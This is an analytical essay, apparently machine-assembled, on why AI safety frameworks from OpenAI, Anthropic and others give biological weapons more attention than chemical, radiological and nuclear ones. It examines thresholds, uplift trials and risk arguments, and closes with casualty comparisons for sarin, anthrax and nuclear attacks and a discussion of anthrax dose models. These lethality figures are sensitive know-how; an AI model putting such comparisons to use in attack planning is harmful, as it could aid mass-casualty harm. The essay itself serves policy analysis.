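# Why AI risk taxonomies give chemical and nuclear weapons less space than biological weapons

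## Four kinds of weapon and how AI risk documents group them

Governments have long grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under a single name, CBRN. Since 2023 the term has also appeared in AI companies' safety policies and in laws about AI, because a model that can teach chemistry or microbiology to a student might also help someone who wants to hurt people. But the four don't get equal attention. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the three dangers that come up most often: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are not listed separately. Whether biological weapons deserve more attention depends partly on what the other three can do, and the four have little in common.

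### Poison, disease, contamination and explosion

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines one as a chemical used to cause intentional death or harm through its toxic properties. The treaty also covers the ingredients and delivery equipment, and it classifies chemicals by purpose, so a substance that is legal in a factory becomes a weapon when someone intends to poison people with it. Mustard and the other blister agents injure many people and kill a small percentage of them, while a few milligrams of the nerve agent VX can kill. An agent's potency is the harm that a given mass of it can do to the people directly exposed to it. Even a very potent chemical does not multiply, so it harms only the people it reaches.

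The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines biological weapons as those that spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants (*Biological weapons*). Almost any disease-causing organism could be used. Past state programmes worked on smallpox, plague and anthrax, as well as foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock, and rice blast, which affects crops. A living agent multiplies inside its victim, so a small dose can cause serious illness, and in some diseases the victim then infects other people. This spread from one victim to the next without further action by the attacker is called self-propagation.

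Only some biological weapons are contagious. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2008 *Bioterrorism Overview* states that smallpox can pass from person to person and anthrax cannot. General descriptions tend to blur this distinction. UNODA warns that biological weapons can be "deadly and highly contagious" and that the diseases would cross borders, which is true of smallpox. But the same page lists anthrax and ricin among the agents that past programmes tried to produce, and neither spreads from person to person. An anthrax attack is roughly like a chemical one, in that a release exposes a limited number of people, except that the victims fall ill hours or days later.

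Toxins are poisons made by living things, and they fall between chemical and biological weapons. Ricin, for example, comes from the castor bean plant, and saxitoxin comes from cyanobacteria. The Chemical Weapons Convention names both, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also bans toxin weapons, so the OPCW counts them as both chemical and biological weapons. They behave like chemical weapons, however. In an OPCW briefing for diplomats, Vignati and Romero Cantú describe toxins as not infectious and unable to replicate, though they can be as toxic as the traditional nerve agents or more so.

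Both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties cover toxins. Crowley and Dando (2023), in *Lost in the Gap*, argue that this has weakened protection, because the people who run each treaty leave toxins to the other. The same ambiguity carries over into AI documents. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI assistance by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, classes ricin as biological in its definitions. That choice is defensible, but moving toxins between the chemical and biological categories changes how many incidents and deaths each one contains, without any change in how dangerous the weapons are.

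The remaining two kinds, radiological and nuclear weapons, both involve radiation but have little else in common. A radiological weapon contaminates an area with radioactive material. The best-known form is the dirty bomb, which combines an ordinary explosive with radioactive material. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them seriously ill, and the explosive itself would do more bodily harm. The damage would be panic, contaminated property and a costly cleanup, over an area of a few blocks or miles, so the commission prefers the phrase "weapon of mass disruption".

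A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and it harms through blast, heat and radiation. The NRC describes the explosion as millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's, with a radiation cloud that could cover thousands of square miles. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Specialists would call this a material chokepoint, meaning a scarce, controlled input whose absence can stop even someone who knows how to build the weapon. Documents about AI often group radiological and nuclear weapons together, although radiological weapons would probably kill the fewest people of the four kinds and nuclear weapons among the most.

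### The vocabulary of AI risk documents

A risk taxonomy is any published document that sorts the dangers of AI into categories. Some are scientific overviews. Others are safety frameworks, in which an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The first safety framework appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, explained in a 2025 report that the frameworks are meant to add a layer of scrutiny for a few extreme risks and leave the rest to ordinary risk management. So a company that leaves a danger out of its framework is not necessarily ignoring it.

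Each entry usually rests on a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what route, and how AI would help. Entries with the same heading can rest on very different threat models. Gupta and colleagues asked volunteers to play a fictional attacker and plan a series of stages. The stages for chemical and biological weapons included making the agent, while those for nuclear weapons ran from acquisition through transport to crossing a border, with no production stage. "Nuclear risk" in that study is therefore closer to smuggling than to bomb-building, and a result about one would be weak evidence about the other.

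Taxonomies also need a severity threshold, the amount of harm a scenario must be able to cause to be included, but there is no agreed figure. Gupta and colleagues set theirs at 100 casualties, which normally include the injured as well as the dead. The UK government's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a comparison, reserves "catastrophic" for events with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. A chemical attack that killed 50 people and injured 500 would meet the first threshold but not the second. The choice of threshold can therefore determine which weapons a document includes before anyone considers what AI contributes.

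A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a framework requires stronger protections, such as the ability to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree. It differs from a severity threshold, which is based on harm. Companies test models before release, and they give any model that crosses the capability threshold tighter security or stricter limits on what it will answer.

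Most capability thresholds rely on uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from an AI model, compared with the other tools available. As a harmless example, a hundred people who have never repaired anything might each try to fix a broken dishwasher. If 60 would succeed with a search engine and some videos, and 70 would succeed with an AI assistant as well, the uplift is ten people in a hundred. Crediting the assistant with all 70 would be a mistake, and judging it by how expert its answers sounded would be a bigger one. Some of the 30 who failed had good instructions but lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Others needed a replacement pump that no shop had in stock, so better advice would not have helped them.

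The comparison depends heavily on the baseline. In the policy excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI measures its models against the tools that people had in 2021. Gupta and colleagues compared theirs with the public tools available at the time. A fixed baseline makes new models look more dangerous as the years pass because it compares them with increasingly outdated tools. With a moving baseline, each model may add only a little to what competing models already offer, so every model passes while the total risk rises. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice between baselines as an open question.

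### Flat lists and ranked documents

Documents that mention these weapons handle them in one of two ways. A flat list names CBRN as a single item. A ranked document singles out one or two of the four and leaves the others in a lesser place or out altogether. METR's comparison from December 2025 contains both kinds:

| How the policy names the weapons | Companies |
|---|---|
| All four, as CBRN | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA |
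| Chemical and biological | OpenAI, Meta, Naver |
| Biological only | Magic, G42 |
| None of them | Cohere |

No company in the table singles out chemical weapons alone, or nuclear weapons alone. Where a policy narrows the list, biology always survives.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved away from grouping all CBRN weapons together. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked CBRN threats as one category. Its April 2025 revision, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, tracks biological and chemical capabilities together. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that nuclear and radiological risks went into a separate set of "Research Categories". Anthropic's May 2025 policy set its thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the 2026 version as having thresholds for chemical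 and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, so its row in the table is already out of date.

Laws mostly keep the flat list. A survey of AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis (2024) quotes a passage from the preamble to the EU's AI Act that names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, without treating any separately. Company documents then adopt the regulators' language. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and with the EU's code of practice. In this framework, CBRN is a single category again. The company says its older, ranked framework, which it uses to manage its most serious risks, remains the foundation.

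A document can list all four kinds of weapon together and still give biological weapons more attention. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in 2025, used the full CBRN list to define the powerful models it targeted, but its more specific demands were about biology. According to Convergence Analysis, the order required companies to report test results on biological weapons, added a rule for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and called for checks on orders of synthetic DNA. METR's comparison also emphasizes biology, though on a smaller scale, by putting the companies' thresholds for all four weapons in a section titled "Biological Weapons Assistance".

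In a flat list, a claim about some of the weapons can pass for a claim about all of them. The Frontier Model Forum classes CBRN scenarios as extreme because they could let people with limited resources cause "severe, widespread, and irreversible harm". It is easy to picture a contagious disease doing this, but the claim is hard to reconcile with what the NRC expects of a dirty bomb, and it is doubtful that people with limited resources could acquire a nuclear weapon. A document that ranks the weapons at least distinguishes between them, although it may not explain the ranking.

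### What a smaller share can mean

A document might give nuclear or chemical weapons less space for any of three reasons. Its writers may think the weapon poses less total danger, counting both how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt. They may think AI adds less to the danger, however large it already is. Or the reason may have nothing to do with danger.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the first two can differ. Suppose weapon A has a one in 1,000 chance of use in any year and would kill a million people, an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Weapon B has a one in 100 chance of use and would kill 1,000 people, an average of ten deaths a year. By total danger, A is a hundred times worse. If AI doubles the chance that someone uses B and doesn't change the chance for A, it adds an average of ten deaths a year through B and none through A. A company that cares about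 the effects of its own product should therefore focus on B.

A small change in the assumptions would reverse this conclusion, though. If AI raised the chance of A by a twentieth, it would add 50 deaths a year, five times as many as it added by doubling the chance of B. A small uplift can therefore matter more than a large one if the harm it makes more likely is much greater. This is why the two questions are easy to confuse, and why anyone arguing for putting biology first needs to answer both how much harm a biological attack could do and how much AI helps someone carry one out.

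The companies' criteria distinguish total danger from the danger AI adds, at least on paper. OpenAI tracks a capability when the risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Of these, "plausible" and "severe" concern total danger, and "net new" concerns what AI adds. The Frontier Model Forum also treats severity and heightened marginal risk as separate tests.

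Unlike the other criteria, "measurable" depends on the company and its tools. A severe and entirely new risk could still fail this criterion, for example because the knowledge needed to write a good test is secret. Other such reasons might be that the company employs biologists but no nuclear engineers, or that it assumes a government agency is handling the risk.

The right response depends on which of the three readings is correct. If nuclear weapons get few pages because AI adds little to the danger, AI companies can reasonably leave most of the work to treaties and inspectors. But if the entry is short because nobody at the company was able to run the test, its length is no evidence that the model is safe.

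## How much space each weapon gets and the reasons given

OpenAI and Anthropic have both shortened lists that once covered all four types of CBRN weapons, and both have published their reasons. They rank biological weapons above chemical ones because a biological attack could do more harm. On nuclear weapons, Anthropic points to scarce materials, and OpenAI adds that it can't fully study the subject without classified information. Other developers, such as Google DeepMind, Amazon and xAI, list the weapons without ranking them.

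### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its revision of 15 April 2025, split the company's CBRN category. Biological and chemical weapons stayed in the Tracked Categories, for which OpenAI tests each major model release and prepares safeguards. Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to the Research Categories, which could contribute to severe harm but don't yet qualify for tracking.

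OpenAI's severity threshold is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, which the company drew partly from Meta's framework. The company does not say which criteria nuclear weapons fail, but its reasons for moving them give some indication.

| Criterion | What it requires | What OpenAI's reasons imply for nuclear weapons |
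|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal route from the AI capability to severe harm | Uncertain, since an attacker needs fissile material and specialized equipment |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm | Probably fails, since a full study needs classified information |
| Severe | A plausible threat model reaches the severity threshold | Passes |
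| Net new | Nobody could get the same result, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Uncertain, since basic design information is already public and materials are scarce |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once it begins | Passes |

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion in the same revision because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It was less explicit about nuclear weapons. It said that building a working weapon takes extensive, classified expertise and that an attacker would also face physical barriers. It concluded that, because of the resources and legal controls involved, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context".

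Physical barriers count against plausibility, and perhaps against "net new", because advice from a model changes little for someone who can't get the material. Classification counts against measurability, which OpenAI's description of its Research Categories suggests was the main problem. A capability goes into that group either because it needs more work before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. The other four Research Categories are traits of AI systems, such as the ability to copy themselves or to underperform deliberately on a test. Nuclear weapons do direct harm, so only the first reason can explain why they are in the group. OpenAI did not claim to have found that AI adds little nuclear risk when it moved them there.

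OpenAI does train its models to refuse requests for help with building nuclear weapons, and it tests those refusals. The tests don't measure whether a model could help someone who got past the refusals. If a model became able to speed up a secret nuclear effort, or to enable someone to make a radiological weapon, OpenAI would consult the US government and strengthen its safeguards. It gives no capability threshold for deciding when a model has reached that point.

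Chemical weapons stayed in the tracked group but lost most of their tests. In a footnote, OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological threats. It gives priority to biological tests because of the "higher potential severity of biological threats", and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. The tests it describes cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release.

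The severity of biological weapons is a good reason to test biology first, but a weaker reason to use biology scores in place of chemistry scores, because a weapon's severity doesn't affect whether one score predicts the other. The substitution is safe as long as models improve at biology first or at both together, since a high biology score then triggers protections that also cover chemistry. It would fail for a model that was unusually good at chemistry. OpenAI offers no evidence on which case is more likely, although general-purpose models trained on much the same scientific literature probably improve at both.

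OpenAI also mentions chemical threats in the lower of its two capability thresholds for the category, but not in the upper one. A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the upper one, "Critical", if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can take a biological threat through the full cycle of engineering and production without human involvement. OpenAI's example of a dangerous new threat is an agent comparable to those in the CDC's top class of biological agents, which it says could kill millions of people because it combines high mortality with ease of transmission. This explanation doesn't fit every agent in the CDC's class, which includes anthrax, a disease that isn't contagious. It doesn't fit chemical agents either, because none of them are transmissible.

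The framework therefore uses severity to rank biological weapons ahead of chemical ones and, within the research group, nuclear weapons ahead of radiological ones. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological risks. In explaining these choices, the company never compares a biological attack with a nuclear one. If severity alone decided the order, nuclear weapons would be near the top.

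### Anthropic's move from four weapons to two

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 had two thresholds for CBRN weapons. A model would cross the lower one if it significantly helped people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them. It would cross the higher one, which Anthropic had added that March, if it substantially advanced the work of a moderately resourced state programme. In the policy's main table, neither threshold specified how much harm the weapon had to be capable of, so, read literally, help with a crude dirty bomb counted as much as help with smallpox.

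Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to require periodic assessments of the company's overall risk. The first, its *Risk Report* (2026), replaced "CBRN" with "CB", for chemical and biological. Anthropic explained in a footnote that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more, whereas access to materials is the greater bottleneck for radiological and nuclear ones. It said the narrower focus was for the time being, and that it was working closely with the US Department of Energy to make sure it modelled nuclear risks adequately.

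Anthropic's reason concerns the danger that AI adds, so it could hold even if the company had access to all the classified tests it wanted. If correct, it would mean that a short entry is all these weapons need, whereas OpenAI's reason would only make a short entry understandable. But Anthropic cites no evidence for it in the footnote. The claim is plausible for nuclear weapons, which need fissile material. It fits radiological weapons less well because a dirty bomb needs no fissile material, and neither company gives a separate reason for setting radiological weapons aside.

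The scarcity of materials can't explain why biology should come ahead of chemistry, either. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a scientific overview written for governments, ranked nuclear weapons lower because their materials are hard to get, yet its conclusion concerned biology. That reason places both chemical and biological weapons ahead of nuclear ones, so focusing on biology alone requires a second argument. Anthropic gives one a few pages after its footnote.

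That second argument is mainly about scale. The company prioritizes biological threats "with pandemic potential" because it thinks an attack could be so damaging that the expected harm is substantial even if few people ever try. It also thinks AI could remove obstacles of knowledge, skill and automation in biology, which would make a catastrophe partly attributable to the model. It considers chemical weapons less likely to cause comparable harm attributable to AI. An attacker would probably have to reach a catastrophic total by "scaling numerous smaller attacks", which would give the authorities chances to detect the campaign before then.

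The point about detection is strongest for a single group that attacks repeatedly. It is weaker if unconnected attackers use the same AI model, because catching one would do little to stop the rest. Anthropic might be expected to consider that case because its product reaches millions of people, but it doesn't discuss it. It does promise to keep examining chemical threats.

Anthropic gives more evidence for its view of biological weapons than for its view of chemical weapons. For biological weapons, it cites several estimates of the global cost of COVID-19, most of them in the trillions of dollars. For chemical weapons, it cites no study or casualty estimate and says only that past attacks have done extreme damage but that the risk is lower. It developed its views with help from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and an expert workshop run by the Frontier Model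 Forum. Anthropic acknowledges that terrorist attacks with either kind of weapon have so far been rare and have caused limited casualties. Its case that biological weapons pose the greater risk therefore depends on the damage done by natural pandemics and on the assumption that an attacker could cause something similar.

### Twelve tests, all in biology

In the February report, two chapters on chemical and biological weapons take up 24 of roughly 100 pages, while nuclear and radiological weapons appear only in a footnote. Both chapter titles mention chemical weapons, but only a few sentences are specifically about them.

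Testing shows the same pattern. For known weapons, Anthropic summarizes its results in a table whose caption promises the "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" of two of its Claude models. All five of the evaluations in it are biological:

- a controlled trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude
- three days of conversations in which biosecurity specialists probed what the model knew
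- long virology tasks that the model had to complete by itself
- virology questions with images
- four tasks from LAB-Bench, a set of tests of practical biology research

A second table covers novel weapons, meaning agents engineered to be worse than anything known, and lists seven more evaluations. Two measure creativity in biology, three cover computational biology and the analysis of genetic data, one is a virology trial with PhD-level experts, and in the last a specialist spent two days discussing the design of biological weapons with the model. All twelve evaluations in the two tables are biological, although the headings name both chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic states that the evaluations for novel weapons focus on biology, but makes no similar remark about the five for known weapons.

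The controlled trial gives the clearest idea of what is missing. Participants had two days to write a plan, which Deloitte graded. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63 percent. This 2.53-fold uplift was slightly below the 2.8-fold threshold Anthropic had set for stronger protections, and every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic could have followed the older convention and treated these numbers as a pass, but it applied the stronger protections because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

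There is no equivalent figure for someone planning a chemical attack. It might be lower than 2.53, because much of the relevant chemistry has been in textbooks for a century and a model would have less to add, or it might be higher. The claim about scale may be reasonable, but this report has no measurement to support the claim that AI helps more with biology than with chemistry. The tests show only that Claude helps with biological planning.

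The safeguards also focus on biology. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its filters on many different questions. Participants try to get the model to answer eight harmful questions, all biological. The company expects a biological project to take months and require dozens of exchanges with the model, so it gives priority to jailbreaks that keep working for a long time. It acknowledges that it would be less confident if short exchanges were enough. The expectation comes from biology alone, and the company does not consider whether the two kinds of weapon might differ on this point.

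### A threshold set by COVID-19

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The threshold for known weapons still concerns people with basic technical training, but the weapon must now have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This phrase, which was not in the 2025 table, sets a minimum severity without giving a number.

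The threshold for novel weapons is more demanding in two ways. The model must be able to replace the scarce human expertise that now limits such projects, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. By "well-resourced" Anthropic means something like a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top universities. The weapon must also be able to cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The February report described damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so the threshold now requires less harm but defines AI's contribution more narrowly.

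A chemical weapon would be unlikely to meet this standard. One of the estimates Anthropic quoted in February is that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and, by 2024, $13.8 trillion in lost output. A chemical attack that killed 1,000 people would be a historic atrocity, but it would take 7,000 of them to match the lower death toll, or 700 attacks that killed 10,000 people each. Matching the economic damage would be no easier, because COVID-19 disrupted work and trade in nearly every country at once. A poison that affects one place would not do that unless fear of it spread much further than the poison.

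A large military campaign might conceivably reach the threshold, and so might a chemical agent with properties that nobody has yet described, but Anthropic has neither in mind when it writes about a team with a few million dollars. For practical purposes, then, the threshold for novel "chemical/biological" weapons is a threshold for biological weapons. Even that is too broad, because the same arithmetic would exclude toxins and agents that behave like anthrax. The standard selects for agents that spread on their own, so a company could use "contagious agents" in the heading and lose very little.

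A chemical attack that killed or gravely injured several thousand people would count as severe harm under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but it would fall short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons by a factor of a thousand or more. It is hard to tell whether it would meet Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, but its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems, and few people would describe even a very bad chemical attack in those terms. The two companies can therefore agree on the facts about chemical weapons and still disagree about whether to include them.

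A nuclear war could easily be worse than COVID-19, although a single bomb would probably kill fewer people than the pandemic did. Severity therefore can't explain why Anthropic has no nuclear threshold, which leaves the claim about materials as the only justification. Nuclear weapons might still come under the policy's threshold for automated research, which covers AI that could replace large teams of top scientists in fields that affect international security, such as weapons development. For now, however, Anthropic tests for that threshold only in AI research.

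### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic published a new risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report kept chemical and biological weapons together in one chapter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted and criticized the document at length and headed his discussion of that chapter "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production". His joke that chemical weapons are only technically included is fair, because the chapter still put pandemic agents first.

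Thezvi agreed with that priority and stated the reason for it more exactly than the companies do. He wrote that a chemical attack would be terrible but a much smaller threat, as would a biological attack that does not sustain itself. Like the COVID-19 standard, this separates agents that spread from agents that don't, so it groups much of what people call biological weapons with nerve gas.

In the August report, Anthropic also estimated the threat from novel weapons. According to thezvi, it gave a 1 to 10 percent chance that any given group with the means would make an attempt, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt would produce something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone would then use it or let it escape. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range he reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade,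 would correspond to about ten such groups.

Even the low end of a range like this can justify attention when the harm is large enough. The report gives the example of a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19, which could mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is roughly consistent with the February estimates, since 1 percent of $14 trillion is $140 billion a year. Thezvi thought several of the probabilities were too low, particularly for an accidental release, which has precedents. He also objected that the revised threshold considers only AI that replaces scarce experts and ignores other ways a model might help.

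These figures improve the biological side of the ranking by making it easier to dispute. However, they are estimates for a weapon worse than COVID-19, which in effect means a contagious one. A comparison would need the same calculation for chemical and nuclear weapons: the chance of an attempt, the chance of success, the chance of use and the likely harm, each with and without AI. For nuclear weapons, the three probabilities would show how much the scarcity of materials matters, and the likely harm would show how low those probabilities would have to be to justify giving the weapon only a footnote.

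In February, Anthropic was highly uncertain whether its best models had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. By August it was acting as though they had, according to a news story carried by the brokerage site Webull. Because the threshold covers both kinds of weapon, such a decision extends the stronger protections to chemical weapons, which get less attention, whatever the tests measured.

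### The argument in numbered steps

The companies' reasons come from footnotes, thresholds and passages that are sometimes far apart. Put together, they make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A chemical attack can harm only a limited number of people.
2. Scarce materials, more than a lack of knowledge, hold back nuclear weapons.
3. What AI supplies is mainly knowledge.
4. Therefore AI adds the most danger in biology.

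Anthropic accepts all four steps in the February report, though never all in one place. OpenAI accepts something like the first when it ranks biological threats as potentially more severe than chemical ones. It accepts part of the second when it mentions fissile material, but mixes this with the separate problem of classified information. It does not draw the fourth step's conclusion.

As stated, the argument arrives at biology by elimination, setting aside chemical weapons for one reason and nuclear weapons for another. None of its three premises is about biology, so the conclusion needs at least two more. One is that some biological attacks have no comparable limit on the number of victims, which is true of contagious agents at most. The other is that a lack of knowledge holds back would-be attackers. If they mainly lack materials or tacit knowledge, biology has a barrier similar to the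 nuclear one, and AI that supplies written knowledge would do less to lower it. Anthropic concedes that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

The second and third premises also depend on each other. Scarce material protects against an attacker with an AI model only if knowledge does not help anyone obtain or produce the material. The word "most" in the conclusion also requires a comparison of sizes, as the example of weapons A and B illustrated. The second premise makes it likely that AI changes the chance of a nuclear attack only a little, but it doesn't establish how little.

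The first premise concerns the total harm a weapon can do, while the second and third concern what AI contributes. A document that relies only on severity, as OpenAI's footnote on biological tests does, gives no reason to think AI helps more with biology than with chemistry. One that relies only on the scarcity of nuclear materials gives no reason to put biology ahead of chemistry. The second premise doesn't clearly cover radiological weapons, because they need no fissile material. The best reason for giving them little space is that a single attack would probably kill few people, which is the reason usually applied to chemical weapons.

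## Whether contagion or potency makes biological weapons more dangerous than chemical ones

The premise that a chemical attack can harm only a limited number of people is a comparison with biological weapons, usually based on contagion. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says that an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike "weapons with more local effects". But a biological weapon can be worse than a chemical one without spreading, if a small amount of it kills as many people as a large amount of poison. The best-known official casualty estimates are based on this potency, because they concern anthrax, which barely spreads between people.

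### How contagion multiplies an attack

Epidemiologists describe contagion with R, the average number of people each case infects. Suppose an attack infects 100 people with a disease whose R is 0.8. They infect 80 others, who infect 64, who infect about 51, and the outbreak dies out. The total number of cases is the initial number divided by one minus R, which here is 100 divided by 0.2, or 500. If R is 1.5, the same 100 people infect 150, who infect 225. After ten rounds of transmission about 17,100 people have caught the disease, and after twenty about a million.

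A chemical agent does not multiply in its victims, as a contagious pathogen does. If a nerve agent injures 100 people, the total stays at 100, and an attacker who wants 200 victims needs roughly twice as much of it or a crowd twice as dense. Some chemical agents are a partial exception because they persist on the ground and can hurt people who pass through later, but they only weaken with time.

The size of the initial attack matters much less with a contagious disease than with a chemical weapon. If each case infects 1.5 other people on average, an attacker who infects 200 people instead of 100 gains a head start of less than two rounds of transmission. A group too small and poor to carry out a large chemical attack might therefore still start a large epidemic, which is the best reason to put contagious agents in a category of their own. It also explains why AI companies worry about novices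 in biology, because a novice who barely succeeds with a contagious disease may start a large epidemic, while the same degree of success with a nerve agent would produce only a small attack.

However, R depends on people as well as the germ, and it falls as they become immune, stay at home or get vaccinated. If the authorities in the example brought R down from 1.5 to 0.5 after the fifth round, the outbreak would end at about 2,800 cases. A high R also doesn't guarantee many deaths. If the disease killed 1 percent of the people who caught it, 17,100 cases would lead to 171 deaths. A disease that killed half would cause 250 deaths in only 500 cases. Contagion produces a catastrophe only when a disease spreads faster than the authorities can stop it and also kills a large share of the people who catch it.

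### Potency and the estimates of 1993

The most useful official comparison of the weapons is in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology until 1995. The report estimates how many people a single attack on a city would kill. For chemical and biological attacks from an aircraft, it models three kinds of weather.

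| Attack | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Sarin (a nerve agent), from an aircraft | 300–700 in the weather worst for the attacker, 3,000–8,000 in the best |
| Anthrax, from an aircraft | 130,000–460,000 in the worst, 1–3 million in the best |
| Atomic bomb of about the size used on Hiroshima | 23,000–80,000 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 570,000–1.9 million |

OTA assumed a city with 3,000 to 10,000 unprotected people per square kilometre and an attacker who released the agent very efficiently. The aircraft carried ten times as much sarin as anthrax by weight. For the bombs, OTA counted everyone inside the area where the blast would flatten wooden houses, and it assumed almost no lethal fallout. It called the estimates rough and the assumptions "somewhat arbitrary".

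In the same weather, anthrax kills between about 300 and 1,750 times as many people as sarin. This difference comes from potency rather than contagion, because OTA counted only people who inhaled the agent directly. OTA assumed that a lethal exposure to sarin was 700 times larger by weight than a lethal exposure to anthrax. Elsewhere, the same report cites animal tests in which 10 grams of anthrax could produce as many casualties as a tonne of nerve agent, a ratio of 100,000 to one. Measures of potency can therefore differ by a factor of more than 100, even within one report.

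The sarin estimates also seem to contain a mistake. OTA gives the atomic bomb and the sarin attack in the best weather the same lethal area, 7.8 square kilometres, and assumes the same population density for both, but it estimates up to 80,000 deaths from the bomb and at most 8,000 from the sarin. For every sarin attack, multiplying OTA's area by its population density gives about ten times as many deaths as OTA printed, while the same calculation for the bombs and for anthrax matches the printed figures. OTA printed 60 to 200 deaths for a missile carrying sarin, but *The Iraqi VX Warhead Threat* (2019) reports OTA's result as about 600 to 2,000, which is the range that fits OTA's area.

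If the areas are correct, sarin from an aircraft would kill about 2,200 to 7,400 people in the weather least favorable to the attacker and 23,000 to 78,000 in the most favorable. Anthrax would still kill about 40 to 175 times as many. The correction matters more for the premise that chemical harm is limited. OTA suggested that chemical weapons might not deserve the name "weapons of mass destruction", which is easier to accept if a planeload of nerve agent kills a few hundred people than if it can kill as many as an atomic bomb. A toll that high would require an unprotected city, ideal weather and an aircraft with a heavy load, so it fits a military attack much better than a terrorist one.

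### Why the anthrax estimates disagree

Like OTA's, other estimates find that anthrax could kill tens of thousands of people or more, but they differ on how much anthrax that would take. *Anthrax revisited*, a review, cites a 1970 World Health Organization estimate that half the weight of anthrax OTA assumed would kill 95,000 people in a city of five million. It also cites Fetter's estimate that a missile carrying anthrax would kill 20,000 to 80,000 people, almost exactly what OTA expected from the atomic bomb.

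In a model that Wein, Craft and Kaplan published in 2003, a far smaller release did similar damage. According to CIDRAP News' *Advance distribution of antibiotics called key to combating anthrax attack* (2003), they simulated an attack on an urban area of 10.8 million people, using a hundredth of the weight of anthrax that OTA had assumed its aircraft would release. The attack infected 1.49 million people and killed 123,400 of them, close to OTA's lowest estimate of deaths, even though authorities began to respond after 48 hours.

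Part of the disagreement is about small doses. *Sverdlovsk Revisited* compares several models of how anthrax infects people, which give very different predictions of how severe an attack would be. It tests them against a 1979 accident in which a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air, and rules out two of them. It also finds that the data count against any model in which a dose below some minimum is harmless. Without a safe minimum, a thin cloud can infect a small fraction of the people across a very wide area, which in a big city is still a lot of people.

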